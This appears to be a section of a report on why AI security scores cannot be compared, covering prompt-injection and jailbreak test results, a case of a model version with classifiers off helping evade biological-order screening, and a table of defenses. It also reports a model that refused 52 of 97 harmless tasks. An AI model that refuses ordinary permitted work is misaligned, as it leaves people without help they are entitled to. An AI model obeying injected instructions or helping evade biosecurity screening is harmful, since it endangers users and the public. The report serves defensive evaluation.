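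### Scores that can't be compared

Even within a single class, a score depends heavily on the test. VentureBeat reports that injections never succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment, even after 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking and no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, about 95% of attacks would have succeeded within 15 attempts. The 78.6% figure therefore suggests that some scenarios were much harder to attack than others, so neither percentage measures the model's general resistance.

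Failure rates also differ between direct and indirect injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones, about 75 times the rate. Part of that gap may come from differences in the attacks and test environments. Treating the direct score as a measure of all injection would still badly underestimate the risk from a stranger's email.

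Jailbreak scores depend on which version of a model is tested and which safeguards are running. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes asking the model for help evading the screening of biological orders. Versions with all the production safeguards refused throughout. An early version with the external classifiers off rarely refused, but after SecureBio told OpenAI, the company supplied an updated version that refused every time.

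A model can also have a low attack success rate because it refuses too many tasks. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests without CaMeL, Fable 5 allowed only 1.5% of the injections, but it also refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks. They suspect that it associated the well-known benchmark with attacks. If so, it might behave differently in a real office.

The late 2026 system cards contain little data for comparing models on recitation. The robustness chapter of OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, for example, has sections on jailbreaks and prompt injection but none on reciting training data. Without recitation scores, nobody can tell whether the current models that best resist jailbreaks also best protect memorized books. The *Harry Potter* experiment doesn't fill this gap, because its results don't rank the four older assistants by safety.

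### Defenses against the three classes

In the table, "measured help" means that attacks succeeded less often in a published test, which may have used only static attacks. Adaptive attackers broke twelve defenses that had earlier shown this kind of help. "Expected from design" means that the result listed after it is predicted from how the defense works. No defense has measured help in all three columns. Extra reasoning and hierarchy training have the best chance of it, but neither has been tested on memorized text.

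| Defense | Jailbreaks | Indirect prompt injection | Training data extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Expected from design: no help | Measured help | Expected from design: no help |
| Classifiers for dangerous topics | Measured help | Measured no help, in the uncertain comparison of Fable 5 with Mythos 5 | Expected from design: no help |
| Recitation filters | Expected from design: no help | Expected from design: no help | Measured help with exact copies, measured no help with restyled ones |
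| Deduplication | Expected from design: no help | Expected from design: no help | Measured help |
| Differential privacy | Expected from design: little help | Expected from design: no help | Measured help |
| Removing dangerous texts before training | Expected from design: help on the removed topics | Expected from design: no help | Expected from design: help with the removed texts |
| More reasoning at run time | Measured help with some attacks, measured no help with others | Measured help | Untested |
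| Hierarchy training | Measured help, with a written policy | Measured help | Untested |
| Divergence patch | Expected from design: no help | Expected from design: no help | Expected from design: help with repeated-word attacks |
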